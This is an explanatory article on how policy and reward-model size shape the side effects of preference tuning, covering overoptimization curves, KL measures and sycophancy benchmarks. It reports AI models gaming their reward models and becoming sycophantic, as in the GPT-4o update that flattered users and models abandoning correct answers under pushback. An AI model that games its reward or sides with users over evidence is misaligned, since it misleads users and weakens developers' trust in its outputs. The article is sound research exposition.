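# How policy size and reward model size shift the side effects of preference tuning

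## What are a policy, a reward model and a side effect of preference tuning?

Preference tuning is the stage of training in which developers adjust a language model toward answers that people prefer. It happens after the model has learned to write text and follow instructions, and it usually involves two models. The policy is the language model being tuned, which users will eventually talk to. The reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number that predicts how much people would like the answer. Tuning changes the policy so that its answers get higher numbers. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

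Because the reward model's score is only a prediction, a policy can raise its score without answering any better. Tuning can also change behavior that nobody set out to change. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update of GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, that endorsed nearly anything users told it, and withdrew the update three days later. In *Lecture 9* of his course on RLHF, Lambert follows OpenAI's explanation that a reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks had overpowered the other rewards. The update did well on offline benchmarks, and trial users preferred it. Expert testers thought it felt off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, which means siding with users because of what they said and not because of the evidence.

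### From raw text to a tuned policy

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next word or word fragment across a very large body of text. The resulting base model can continue almost any passage but does not reliably answer questions. Developers then apply supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the base model to imitate good answers to prompts. They rarely stop there, for reasons Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians. Good demonstrations are expensive, there is seldom one correct answer for qualities such as tone or harmlessness, and people find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

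The next step is to collect comparisons. The fine-tuned model writes two answers to the same prompt, and an annotator marks the better one. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) paid crowdworkers about $3,000 to compare answers to 10,000 instructions.

The comparisons train the reward model. Developers usually take a pretrained language model, remove the layer that predicts the next word, and attach one that outputs a single number. They then fit that number to the annotators' choices with the Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical model of paired contests:

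P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the two scores. If they are equal, the chance that an annotator prefers A is 50%. It rises to about 73% if A scores 1 point higher and about 88% if A scores 2 points higher. The chance depends only on the difference between the scores, so a reward score has no natural zero, and researchers often shift the scores so that the starting policy averages 0.

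Finally, developers optimize the policy against the reward model. In reinforcement learning, the policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm, often proximal policy optimization (PPO), makes high-scoring answers more likely in small steps. Most methods subtract from the score a penalty that grows as the policy drifts from its starting point, because the reward model was trained on the starting policy's answers and may score very different ones inaccurately. Best-of-n sampling gets a similar result without changing any weights. The starting policy writes n answers, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the top one. A larger n means stronger optimization.

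Direct preference optimization (DPO) drops the separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) starts from the same penalized objective, whose best solution has a closed form. Each answer's probability is its probability under the starting policy multiplied by exp(r/β) and normalized, where r is the answer's reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. Solving for r gives β times the logarithm of the ratio of the answer's probability under the tuned policy to its probability under the starting policy, plus a term that is the same for every answer to that prompt. That term cancels when two answers are compared, so this scaled log ratio can replace the reward scores in the Bradley–Terry formula, and tuning becomes a classification task on preference pairs.

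In ordinary DPO, the policy acts as its own reward model, so there is no separate reward model to enlarge. Online DPO adds a separate judge that picks the better of two new answers from the current policy, and the DPO update uses those choices. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) tuned creative-writing policies this way in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, and could vary the judge and the policy independently.

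### Proxy score and gold score

A researcher needs two scores to see when tuning stops helping. The proxy score comes from the reward model used to tune the policy, and the gold score comes from a separate reference that stands for true quality. Both usually rise early in tuning. Overoptimization is the stage when the proxy score is still rising but the gold score is falling.

Human judgment would be the obvious gold score, but it is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) point out that estimating preference probabilities accurately takes many labels, and more still when the effects are small and the curve has many points. They instead used a large reward model, with 6 billion parameters, in place of human judges. This gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters,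 on those labels, setting a tenth aside for testing. They then optimized policies against a proxy alone and scored the results with both models. The gold model can score new answers at any point in the tuning run, and it applies the same standard each time, unlike a panel of annotators.

Dubois and colleagues used commercial language models to simulate annotators for about a fiftieth of the price of crowdworkers. Without added noise, the simulated annotators agreed with the majority vote of three people 65% of the time, compared with 66% for a human whose vote was held out. But policies tuned on labels from a single GPT-4 prompt showed no overoptimization, while policies tuned on human labels did. Overoptimization reappeared when the team used 13 different simulated annotators and flipped a quarter of the labels at random. The researchers suspect that inconsistent labels produce a worse reward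 model. Noise can't be the whole explanation, because Gao and colleagues saw overoptimization even with perfectly consistent labels. Still, simulated annotators that are too consistent can make a tuning method look safer than it is.

A gold model is also limited by its own training. The 32-billion-parameter gold judge used by Raychev and colleagues agreed with the ordering implied by Reddit votes on 79% of held-out pairs of human-written stories. Raychev and colleagues warn that this does not show the judge is reliable on stories written by a heavily tuned policy.

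Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup measures the mismatch between the proxy and the labels, but not any mismatch between the labels and what people actually want. This second mismatch matters more for side effects than for quality. If annotators tend to prefer answers that flatter them, a gold model trained on their choices will give flattery higher scores, so the gold score can rise while the policy becomes more sycophantic. Watching for a falling gold score therefore can't replace testing for the side effect directly.

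### How far tuning has moved the policy

Both scores need a horizontal axis, some measure of how hard the policy has been pushed. Tuning strength is the general name, and researchers measure it by training steps, by n, by the proxy score or by KL divergence. The last of these compares two probability distributions, here the tuned policy and the starting one:

KL = the average of ln( p_tuned(y) / p_start(y) ) over answers y written by the tuned policy

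KL divergence is measured here in nats. A divergence of 2 nats means the tuned policy's answers are, in the geometric mean, e² or roughly seven times as likely under the tuned policy as under the starting policy. Zero means the policy hasn't changed. Gao and colleagues plot their curves against the distance d, the square root of the KL divergence, because KL behaves like a squared distance. They also found that proxy scores eventually grow roughly linearly with d.

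For best-of-n there is a formula that needs no measurement:

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

Let u be an answer's rank by reward among all the answers the starting policy might give, scaled from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A single random answer is equally likely to fall anywhere on that scale, while the best of n answers has density n·u^(n−1), which is concentrated near 1. The KL divergence of best-of-n sampling from the starting policy is the average of ln(n·u^(n−1)) under that density. Since ln u averages −1/n under the same density, the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. By the same reasoning, *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) gives the chance that the chosen answer outscores a fresh one from the starting policy as n/(n + 1).

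| n | KL (nats) | d | Chance of outscoring a fresh answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 94.1% |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.4 | 99.9% |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.2 | 99.998% |

Each extra nat takes more samples than the one before. Going from 16 samples to 1,000 adds about 4 nats, and so does going from 1,000 to 60,000. The last column is based only on the proxy's scores, and the gold score may be falling at the same time.

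The formula is an upper bound on the KL divergence, though for years many papers used it as an equality. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) shows the gap with a model that can give only two answers, each with probability one half. For this model, the true KL divergence never exceeds ln 2, about 0.7 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is close to the true value when the n samples are unlikely to contain a repeat, roughly when n² times the probability of the most likely answer is far below 1. Paragraph-length answers normally meet that condition, but the single-letter answers that many tests of side effects ask for do not. So a figure of 5.9 nats describes drift over long answers to the tuning prompts, not how far the policy has moved on a two-option question about politics.

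KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing methods. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning moves the policy much further in KL than best-of-n does for the same gain or damage. KL also rises when a policy drifts in directions unrelated to reward. It works well for comparisons within one method, but Gao and colleagues also found that the curves for different methods line up better when plotted against the proxy score.

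### Side effects and how to test for them

A side effect is a change in behavior that the tuning objective did not specify. The simplest example is a change in length. Asked "What is the capital of Australia?", a policy might answer "Canberra" before tuning and "Great question! The capital is Canberra, a planned city that…" afterwards. Dubois and colleagues found that the average answer grew from 278 to 570 characters under best-of-16. Their annotators tended to prefer long answers. A side-effect curve plots the size of such a change against tuning strength.

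Sycophancy comes in at least two kinds, which need different tests. One is opinion agreement, where the policy sides with the user on questions that have no correct answer. Suppose a user writes, "I have run a bakery for twenty years and I think shops should close on Sundays. Should they, (A) yes or (B) no?" The policy picks (A), but it picks (B) for a user who states the opposite view. Researchers report the share of answers that match the user's stated view, most often on question sets that Perez and colleagues published in 2022. On those sets, 50% would mean no lean toward the user.

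Capitulation is sycophancy on factual questions. For example, a user asks how many bones an adult human has, and the policy correctly answers 206. The user objects, "I'm fairly sure it's 208," and the policy replies, "You're right, sorry, it's 208." The score is the share of correct answers that the policy drops under pressure. Tests differ in the pressure they apply. In one test used in *No Matter Who You Are* (2026), the user only objects: "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." In others, the user states a wrong answer, sometimes before the model has answered, as in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2023), where the user endorses a false sum.

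The choice of pressure changes the result. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026), bare pushback flipped 38.6% of the eligible answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct but only 10.7% from Mistral-7B-Instruct, a model of similar size. A wrong answer is also weak evidence of sycophancy unless the model knew the right one, so *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) counts only questions that the model answers correctly under a neutral prompt. Even then, a reversal may be reasonable, because a user's objection can carry real information. *BASIL* (2025) criticizes the practice of counting switches on these grounds. This criticism is strongest when the user offers an argument and weaker when the user only asks whether the model is sure.

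A stated view is the opinion or self-description a model gives when asked directly, with no user opinion in the prompt. For example, a policy asked only "Should shops close on Sundays?" might answer, "No, owners should decide for themselves." If it gave that answer 50% of the time before tuning and 80% of the time afterwards, its stated view has shifted by 30 percentage points.

Stated views and opinion agreement are easy to confuse, because a model that holds a view will agree with every user who shares it. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) separates them by asking each question twice, once as a user on each side. On cats versus dogs, the model was sycophantic, agreeing with users on one side 100% of the time and on the other 95%. On remote work, it always agreed with one side but agreed with the other only 10% of the time. A test that included only users on the side it always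 agreed with would have recorded perfect sycophancy, even though the model mostly had a firm opinion.

All of these scores have to be compared with the policy's scores before preference tuning. The side effect is the difference between the two, which can be small or negative even when the final score is high. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three families of open models at each training stage for opinion agreement, capitulation and excessive validation of the user's self-image. In all nine comparisons, the model after supervised fine-tuning already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score it had after preference tuning. Preference tuning raised the score in only four of the nine, by 4.2 points on average. In Tülu 3 8B, opinion agreement was 72.1% in the base model, 84.8% just before DPO and 92.0% after it, while the same DPO stage lowered capitulation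 from 50.9% to 45.1%. These models have 3 to 8 billion parameters, and much of their fine-tuning data came from larger models that had been through preference tuning, so the study doesn't rule out that preference tuning contributed to their sycophancy in other ways.

### What "larger" means

Size here means parameter count, the number of adjustable weights in a model, usually given in millions (M) or billions (B). Larger models usually differ in other ways too. Running the same text through a model with five times the parameters takes roughly five times the computation, and developers often train larger models on more text. A larger model therefore comes out of pretraining more skilled. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the 6B policy had a higher gold score than the 1.2B policy before optimization began, so it had less to gain. Raychev and colleagues took all their policies and judges from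 one model family, Qwen3, but caution that they did not isolate parameter count from other differences between the models.

An experimenter can change the size of one model while keeping the prompts, preference pairs and tuning method fixed, but keeping its pretraining and starting skill fixed is much harder. When larger policies are found to flatter more, they have therefore usually also been trained with more computation and are more capable, and they may have been more inclined to flatter before preference tuning began.

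If the reward model stays the same and the policy grows, does the same amount of tuning produce a larger side effect, or does the side effect appear earlier in tuning? If the policy stays the same and the reward model grows, does the side effect appear later, shrink, or stay the same because the preference labels favor it?

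## How can one tell a curve that has moved from one that has changed shape?

Suppose a policy's true quality peaks at a KL divergence of 7 nats when developers tune it against a small reward model, and at 20 nats when they use a larger one. If the second curve is just a stretched copy of the first, they can run cheap experiments on small models, measure how the stretch grows with size, and predict what a large model will do. If the second curve has a different shape, predictions from the small models can be wrong. A side effect that rises steadily in every small model might stay flat in a large one, or appear abruptly at a tuning strength nobody tried.

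A curve has *moved* if sliding or stretching its axes lays it on top of the old curve. Otherwise, it has *changed shape*. The details of applying this test differ between the two kinds of curve that matter here. Gold quality rises and then falls, forming a hump. A rate such as sycophancy can only run from 0% to 100%, and it usually forms an S.

### The hump

Gao and colleagues fitted one formula to best-of-n sampling and another to reinforcement learning:

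Best-of-n: R = d(a − b·d)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·ln d)

R is the gain in gold score over the starting policy, and d is the distance, the square root of the KL divergence. Roughly, a sets how fast quality rises and b sets how strongly the curve bends back down. The researchers found both formulas by trying candidates on their data, not from theory. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right at the start of tuning, because its slope at d = 0 is infinite.

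The peak is where the slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is a − 2bd, so the peak distance is a/2b, and substituting that into the formula gives a height of a²/4b. (A caption in the paper labels a/2b as the maximum score, but it is the distance.) For reinforcement learning the slope is a − b·ln d − b, so the peak distance is exp(a/b − 1). At that point a − b·ln d equals b, so the height is b times the peak distance.

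Now measure each curve in units of its own peak. Let u be the distance divided by the peak distance, and divide the gain by the peak height. The two formulas become:

Best-of-n: u(2 − u)

Reinforcement learning: u(1 − ln u)

Both a and b have dropped out. Within either formula, then, changing a and b can only rescale the axes. Two curves from the same formula always have the same shape, whatever the sizes of the models behind them. Switching from best-of-n to reinforcement learning does change the shape:

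| Distance, relative to peak | KL, relative to peak | Share of peak gain, best-of-n | Share of peak gain, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 75% | 85% |
| 1 | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 1.5 | 2.25 | 75% | 89% |
| 2 | 4 | 0% | 61% |
| 2.72 | 7.39 | −195% | 0% |

At twice the peak distance, best-of-n has lost everything it gained and reinforcement learning has lost 39%. If this loss differs between a small model and a large one tuned by the same method, the curve has changed shape, because changing a and b alone cannot produce the difference.

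A curve can move a long way without changing shape. For example, suppose a = 1 in the reinforcement learning formula. If b is 0.5, quality peaks at 1.36, at a distance of 2.72 (a KL of 7.4 nats). If b is 0.4, quality peaks at 1.79, at a KL of 20.1 nats. This 20% cut in b almost triples the KL that the policy can use before quality falls, because the peak distance depends exponentially on a/b. Best-of-n is much less sensitive. With a = 1, the same cut moves its peak from 1 nat to 1.56, or from about 6 samples to about 12.

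At a KL of 16 nats, the policy with b = 0.5 is past its peak and getting worse, while the policy with b = 0.4 is still improving. The two policies are at different places on the same curve, but someone who measured only near 16 nats would see tuning hurt one and help the other, and might conclude that they behave in fundamentally different ways.

Other changes also rescale the curve without changing its shape. Multiplying a and b by the same factor changes the peak's height but not its distance. Gao and colleagues also considered what should happen if developers collect fresh labels and retrain the reward model k times during tuning. If a and b stay constant and the distances add up, a becomes a + b·ln k. This moves the peak k times further out and makes it k times higher. Gao and colleagues expect this to hold only up to some maximum k.

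### A formula can settle the question in advance

The finding that size only moves the curve depends on the formula used. A researcher who fits that formula to every model size will get this result because the formula cannot represent a change in shape.

Gao and colleagues also tried formulas that allow the curve's shape to vary. One was d(a − b·d^γ), where γ is a third number to fit. Setting γ to 1 gives the best-of-n formula, and a γ close to 0 closely approximates the reinforcement learning formula. Dividing by the peak leaves u(1 + γ − u^γ)/γ, so a and b drop out as before and only γ controls the shape. The best fits for reinforcement learning had a small γ, and the researchers preferred the simpler formula, which is sensible for making predictions. A direct test of whether shape depends on size would fit γ separately at each size and check whether it changes with size.

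They also tried d(a − b·ln(1 + d)), which has a sensible slope at the start but extrapolated substantially worse. Changing a and b can change the shape of this curve because the 1 inside the logarithm fixes a scale. The curve looks like the best-of-n hump when a/b is small and like the reinforcement learning hump when a/b is large. So a change in a and b that only moves the curve under one formula can change its shape under another.

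Noisy data often aren't enough to distinguish between formulas. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tuned policies of three sizes with DPO and two related methods, and asked GPT-4 how often each policy's summaries beat those in the dataset. The reinforcement learning formula fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL, but a quadratic in d, which has the best-of-n shape, fitted about as well. The two shapes are hard to tell apart near the peak and differ most well past it. If tuning raised the win rate by 20 points, the two shapes would differ by about 3 points at 1.5 times the peak distance. The team evaluated on 256 prompts, so any win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3 points.

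Even the decline may not be a given. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, prove a ceiling on the gain in gold score:

gain ≤ σ·√(2·min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

K is the KL divergence the policy may use, M is the number of comparisons that trained the reward model, σ is the spread of true quality among answers, and p is the fraction of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. K and M each limit how much quality can improve. A policy limited to K nats can do about as well as picking the best of e^K random answers, which is about σ√(2K) above average if quality is normally distributed. But M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and the labels give no information about any others. The ceiling therefore rises linearly with d until K reaches roughly ln(pM), and then stays flat.

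This curve levels off where Gao and colleagues' curve declines, but it rescales in the same way. More data moves its corner outward and upward by the same factor. If we ignore p, increasing the number of comparisons M from 600 to 300,000 raises √(ln M) from 2.5 to 3.6, which moves the corner about 40% further out and 40% higher.

The ceiling applies to a policy that makes the best possible use of the data, and a real policy tuned too hard can fall well below it. The experiments don't settle whether real curves flatten or fall, because Aouad and colleagues fitted only the highest gain reached at each amount of data. Different formulas fitted those peaks almost equally well. With a 0.6B reward model and consistent labels, √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variance and ln M explained 99.0%. With noisy labels, ln M was slightly ahead. With a 4B reward model, √(ln M) had a larger but still small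 lead (97.0% against 96.3% in one of the two comparisons).

### The S-curve

Side effects such as sycophancy are usually reported as percentages, which distort comparisons between policies with different starting rates.

Suppose a policy can give only two answers to a question, one that agrees with the user and one that disagrees. The closed-form solution behind DPO multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(r/β). Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, point out that nobody can sample from this ideal policy exactly, because doing so would mean summing over every possible continuation of the text. With two answers the sum is trivial. Dividing one probability by the other and taking the logarithm gives:

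log-odds of agreeing = starting log-odds + push

The log-odds of a share s are ln(s/(1 − s)), so a share of 50% has log-odds of 0, 10% has −2.2 and 90% has +2.2. The push is the reward for agreeing minus the reward for disagreeing, divided by the penalty strength β. Tuning makes the policy more agreeable exactly when the reward model scores the agreeing answer higher.

Take two policies, one that agrees with users 10% of the time before tuning and one that agrees 30% of the time, and give both the same push:

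| Push | Starts at 10% | Starts at 30% | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 30% | 20 |
| 1 | 23% | 54% | 31 |
| 2 | 45% | 76% | 31 |
| 3 | 69% | 90% | 21 |
| 4 | 86% | 96% | 10 |

The gap between the two policies is 1.35 in log-odds in every row, so the second curve is the first one shifted 1.35 units along the push axis. In percentage points, the gap grows from 20 to 31 after a push of 2, then shrinks to 10 after a push of 4. Neither change shows that the second policy is more or less vulnerable to tuning, since both policies received the same push throughout.

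This suggests what size would do if it only moved the curve. A larger policy that is more inclined to agree before tuning would start further along the S. A larger reward model that favors agreement more or less strongly would change how far the same amount of tuning shifts the policy, which stretches or compresses the curve. To separate the two effects, one can convert the agreement rates before and after tuning to log-odds and subtract.

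Converting to log-odds can change how the sizes of measured shifts compare. Yang and colleagues found that opinion agreement in Tülu 3 8B rose about 7 points during DPO, while capitulation fell about 6 points. In log-odds, these changes are +0.72 and −0.23, so the shift in opinion agreement is about three times as large.

The model has two important limits. The first is that it describes a penalized optimum, and other tuning methods trace curves with different shapes, as with the hump. Under best-of-n, if the reward model always prefers agreement, the user sees a disagreeing answer only when all n samples disagree. The share of agreeing answers is therefore 1 − (1 − s)^n, where s is the starting share. With n = 4, a policy starting at 10% reaches 34% and a policy starting at 30% reaches 76%. In log-odds those are gains of 1.6 and 2.0, so the two policies no longer shift by the same amount.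 Instead, the 10% policy needs about 3.4 times as many samples as the 30% policy to reach any given share.

The other limit is that a benchmark averages over many questions. An average of 10% could mean that the policy agrees 10% of the time on every question, or that it agrees 99.9% of the time on a tenth of the questions and 0.1% of the time on the rest. A push of 2 raises the first policy's average to 45% but the second's only to 11%. Average curves can therefore differ in shape even when every question gets the same push, so it's worth checking the rates question by question before concluding that size changed the shape of a sycophancy curve.

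### What would count as a change of shape

Four findings would be hard to explain by sliding or stretching, and each has an ordinary explanation to rule out first.

A side effect has a threshold if it is absent up to some model size or tuning strength and then appears. In the two-answer model, any push changes the log-odds immediately, but if the starting rate is very low, the change can look like a threshold on a percentage scale. A policy that agrees 0.1% of the time would agree 0.7% of the time after a push of 2, 5% after a push of 4, and 52% after a push of 7. Plotted as percentages, these rates look flat and then jump, but in log-odds they form a straight line. A real threshold would still show as a kink in log-odds.

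A reversed sign means that tuning raises the rate in small models and lowers it in large ones. Stretching a rising S-shaped curve cannot make it fall. In the two-answer model, the sign reverses only if the reward model's preference between the two answers flips. Hump-shaped curves have to be compared from the beginning of tuning, because one copy of a hump can be rising while another is falling at the same KL, as in the earlier comparison at 16 nats.

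A curve turns a second time if it rises, falls and then recovers, or if it falls, recovers and then falls again. Khalaf and colleagues claim that this can't happen for best-of-n and similar methods. They list four possible curves for true quality as optimization gets stronger: steady improvement, a rise followed by a fall, a fall followed by a rise, and immediate decline. Which one occurs depends on whether true quality is rising or falling at the bottom and the top of the reward model's scale.

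Their theorem is too strong as they state it, since it covers any bounded measure of true quality. Rank answers by proxy score from 0 to 1, and suppose the true quality of an answer at rank u is u − u^10 + u^100. This rises for most of the scale, dips among the high-scoring answers, and recovers at the very top. The average quality of the best of n answers is then n/(n + 1) − n/(n + 10) + n/(n + 100), which rises from 0.42 for a single answer to 0.55 at n = 4, falls to 0.45 at n = 25, and rises again to 0.92 at n = 1,000. A researcher who stopped at n = 25 would have seen what looked like ordinary overoptimization. The four-curve list is safe if true quality changes direction at most once along the proxy scale, which may be common.

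The last candidate is a plateau instead of a decline. Rafailov and colleagues saw little or no decline in their 6.9B policy when they tuned it with IPO, a variant of DPO with a different loss function. But that policy also kept its KL much lower, so it may not have gone far enough to decline. Quality also changes little near the peak of a hump. Under the reinforcement learning formula, it stays within 5% of its peak from about half the peak KL to about 1.8 times the peak KL. In the example with b = 0.4, that range runs from 10 nats to 35. With a 5% measurement error, a run that ended anywhere in that range would look like a plateau. To show a real plateau, a run has to reach several times the KL at which the smaller model peaked.

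### The choice of horizontal axis

All of this depends on a fair way to line up two models on the horizontal axis, but the same two models can rank differently by training steps, KL divergence and proxy score.

Steps are the easiest measure to record but the hardest to compare across policies, because policies move at different rates. Gao and colleagues found that without a KL penalty, KL grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, so d grows roughly in proportion to steps. Their 6B policy had moved less than their 1.2B policy after the same number of steps. Rafailov and colleagues likewise found that their 1B policy ended up at much higher KL than the larger ones under the same settings. If two policies both peak in quality at d = 2.72, but the small one moves 0.02 per step and the large one 0.01, the small policy peaks at step 136 and the large one at step 272. The large policy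 then looks twice as robust when measured by steps, even though both peak at the same KL.

Whether a curve appears to have moved can also depend on whether it is plotted against KL or proxy score. When Gao and colleagues added a KL penalty to reinforcement learning, the policy reached a higher proxy score at any given KL but no higher gold score. The curve of gold score against KL therefore stayed the same, but gold score was lower at any given proxy score. Proxy scores also need calibrating before they can be compared across reward models. Setting the starting policy's average score to 0 isn't enough, so Gao and colleagues also rescaled each reward model's scores to match the gold model's confidence on held-out comparisons.

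Raychev and colleagues ran into all of these problems. With a 4B judge that reasons before giving its verdict, their 8B policy reached its best gold rating around step 130, and their 4B policy around step 320. The larger policy therefore peaked much earlier in steps, the reverse of the imaginary case above. It may have moved away from its starting point faster, or it may have run into the judge's weaknesses at a shorter distance. The KL measurements can't distinguish these explanations. The saved values were smoothed in at least one experiment, some were negative, and Raychev and colleagues decline to draw conclusions from them. When they varied the size of the judge instead, they fit each judge's ratings separately, so a rating of 1,000 under one judge isn't equivalent to 1,000 under another.

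## Does a larger reward model delay the point where true quality falls?

Larger reward models delayed the fall in true quality in the experiments that have measured this directly. The clearest is still the one Gao and colleagues published in October 2022. They trained reward models spanning a thousandfold range of sizes and optimized the same policy against each. The larger the reward model, the further they could push the policy before its gold score fell. It is less certain why this happens, and how much of the benefit a developer could get from more preference data or several small reward models instead.

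### A thousandfold range of sizes

The policy always had 1.2 billion parameters. The reward models ranged from 3M to 3B parameters, and each learned from the same 90,000 comparisons, labeled by the 6B gold model. Gao and colleagues then optimized the policy with PPO, without a KL penalty, and separately with best-of-n sampling, using up to 60,000 answers per prompt. They excluded two reward models smaller than 3M, which barely beat chance at predicting the labels.

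One of their prompts was a riddle: "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Of 10 answers, the one a 12M reward model scored highest was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Of 100 answers, the highest-scoring was a sentence about tornadoes, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Results on single prompts are erratic, and the smooth hump from the previous section appears only in averages over many prompts.

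Gao and colleagues could use the same a for every size of reward model in their reinforcement learning formula. But b, which bends the curve back down, fell by roughly the same amount with each tenfold increase in the reward model's parameters. Under best-of-n, a and b both changed smoothly with size, and b again fell.

A lower b makes little difference early in tuning and a great deal of difference late. Suppose a is 1, and b starts at 0.50 and drops by 0.05 with each tenfold increase in size. These values are invented, but the three increases match the real range from 3M to 3B:

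| Reward model | b | KL at the peak (nats) | Peak gain | Gain at 4 nats | Gain at 100 nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3M | 0.50 | 7 | 1.36 | 1.31 | −1.51 |
| 30M | 0.45 | 12 | 1.53 | 1.38 | −0.36 |
| 300M | 0.40 | 20 | 1.79 | 1.45 | 0.79 |
| 3B | 0.35 | 41 | 2.24 | 1.51 | 1.94 |

The size of the reward model makes little difference when tuning is light. At 4 nats, the largest reward model gives only 16% more improvement than the smallest. At 100 nats, the policy tuned with the smallest is worse than it was before tuning, while the policy tuned with the largest is not far past its peak quality.

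The peak also moves further with each step down the table, but this can't continue indefinitely. If b kept falling at the same rate, it would reach zero after ten tenfold increases in reward model size, and quality would never decline however hard anyone tuned the policy. Gao and colleagues tested no reward model above 3B, half the size of their gold model, so their data can't show where the trend breaks.

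The best-of-n formula passed an unusually strict test. Gao and colleagues chose it using data from up to 1,000 samples (about 6 nats) before collecting data up to 60,000 samples (about 10 nats), and it predicted the new part of the curves accurately. Their test for reinforcement learning was weaker. They fitted the formula to the early part of each curve and checked it against the rest, but they had already seen the whole curves when they chose the formula. Both tests covered harder tuning with reward models they had already studied, not reward models of a new size.

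*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2024) repeated the experiment with openly available models and found a similar trend with size. It used a 1.4B policy, reward models of 7M, 44M and 1.3B, and a 7B gold model trained on human preferences. Under best-of-n with perfectly consistent labels, any decline in true quality was hard to see, partly because the experiment was limited to 12,500 samples per prompt (8.4 nats). Flipping a quarter of the labels at random made the decline visible.

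The policy also moved more slowly when tuned against a larger reward model, so the 1.3B runs were given 6,000 PPO steps instead of 3,000. Measured in training steps, the decline therefore comes later with a larger reward model, both because true quality peaks at a higher KL and because the policy takes longer to get there.

Work since 2022 has added little direct evidence on the question. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026), which tabulates how safety problems change with scale, still cites Gao and colleagues for the effect of reward model size on overoptimization. In the largest recent addition, Raychev and colleagues found that a 4B policy kept benefiting as they enlarged the judge to 14B.

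### Noise and unfamiliar answers

Gao and colleagues offer two explanations for why gold scores fall short of proxy scores. Both are versions of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

The first, regressional Goodhart, is about noise. Suppose the proxy score is the true quality of an answer plus some independent random error. Picking the answer with the highest proxy score then favors good answers and also lucky ones. If quality and error are both normally distributed, the expected improvement in true quality is the improvement in proxy score multiplied by

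Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

If the error has a quarter of the variance of quality, this fraction is 0.8, so an answer that scores 2 points above average on the proxy is 1.6 points better on average. This kind of noise can lower the slope of the gold curve, but it can't make gold scores peak and then fall. Gao and colleagues interpret the gap between the proxy's slope and a as the effect of this noise.

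Gao and colleagues explain the peak in true quality by extremal Goodhart, which is failure on answers unlike those the reward model saw in training. In their example, if longer answers in the training data were usually better, the reward model may learn that longer is always better. The policy then keeps writing longer answers after the extra length stops helping, and is still rewarded for it. They think this effect is mostly responsible for b. On this account, b falls as reward models get larger because larger models are more robust to unfamiliar answers.

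The account fits the curves, but Gao and colleagues did not test it separately. They acknowledge that noise violating their assumptions could also make gold scores fall. For example, if a reward model is usually accurate but occasionally overrates an answer by an enormous amount, a long enough search would find those mistakes, even among familiar answers.

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence for the length example in *WorldPM*. They trained reward models of 1.5B, 7B and 72B parameters on 15 million pairs of answers from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, using the difference in votes as the label. Early in training, the models relied heavily on length, picking the right answer 82% of the time when it was the longer one but only 57% when it was the shorter one. With more data, accuracy stayed about the same when the longer answer was right and kept rising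 when the shorter one was. The link between the models' choices and answer length weakened with both more data and more parameters, but it always remained stronger than the link between human votes and length.

The difference also appeared during optimization. Wang and colleagues generated 256 answers to each prompt from the same 7B policy and had reward models of different sizes choose the best. The 72B model chose shorter answers than the 7B model. Its choices scored clearly better on Arena Hard, a benchmark whose language-model judge is told to value conciseness. On Alpaca Eval, whose judge favors long answers, the two models' choices scored similarly until the researchers corrected for length.

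One would expect this if larger reward models avoid the length trap. But Wang and colleagues compared the two sizes only at 256 samples, a fairly gentle tuning strength of about 4.5 nats of KL, so their results can't show where true quality peaks for either size.

### Size or data?

Larger reward models cost more to pretrain and run. If the point where true quality falls depends on the reward model's accuracy in predicting preferences rather than its size, a developer might delay that point just as much by collecting more comparisons for a small reward model.

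Gao and colleagues fixed the reward model at 12M parameters and varied the amount of data. More data gave higher gold scores and less overoptimization, though the coefficients a and b changed less regularly than they did with reward model size. They also varied data and size together for best-of-n. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Above that, all of them improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster.

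Reward models of every size needed roughly the same number of comparisons to get started, though one might have expected larger ones to need fewer. Gao and colleagues are cautious about this finding because it contradicted some of OpenAI's other internal results.

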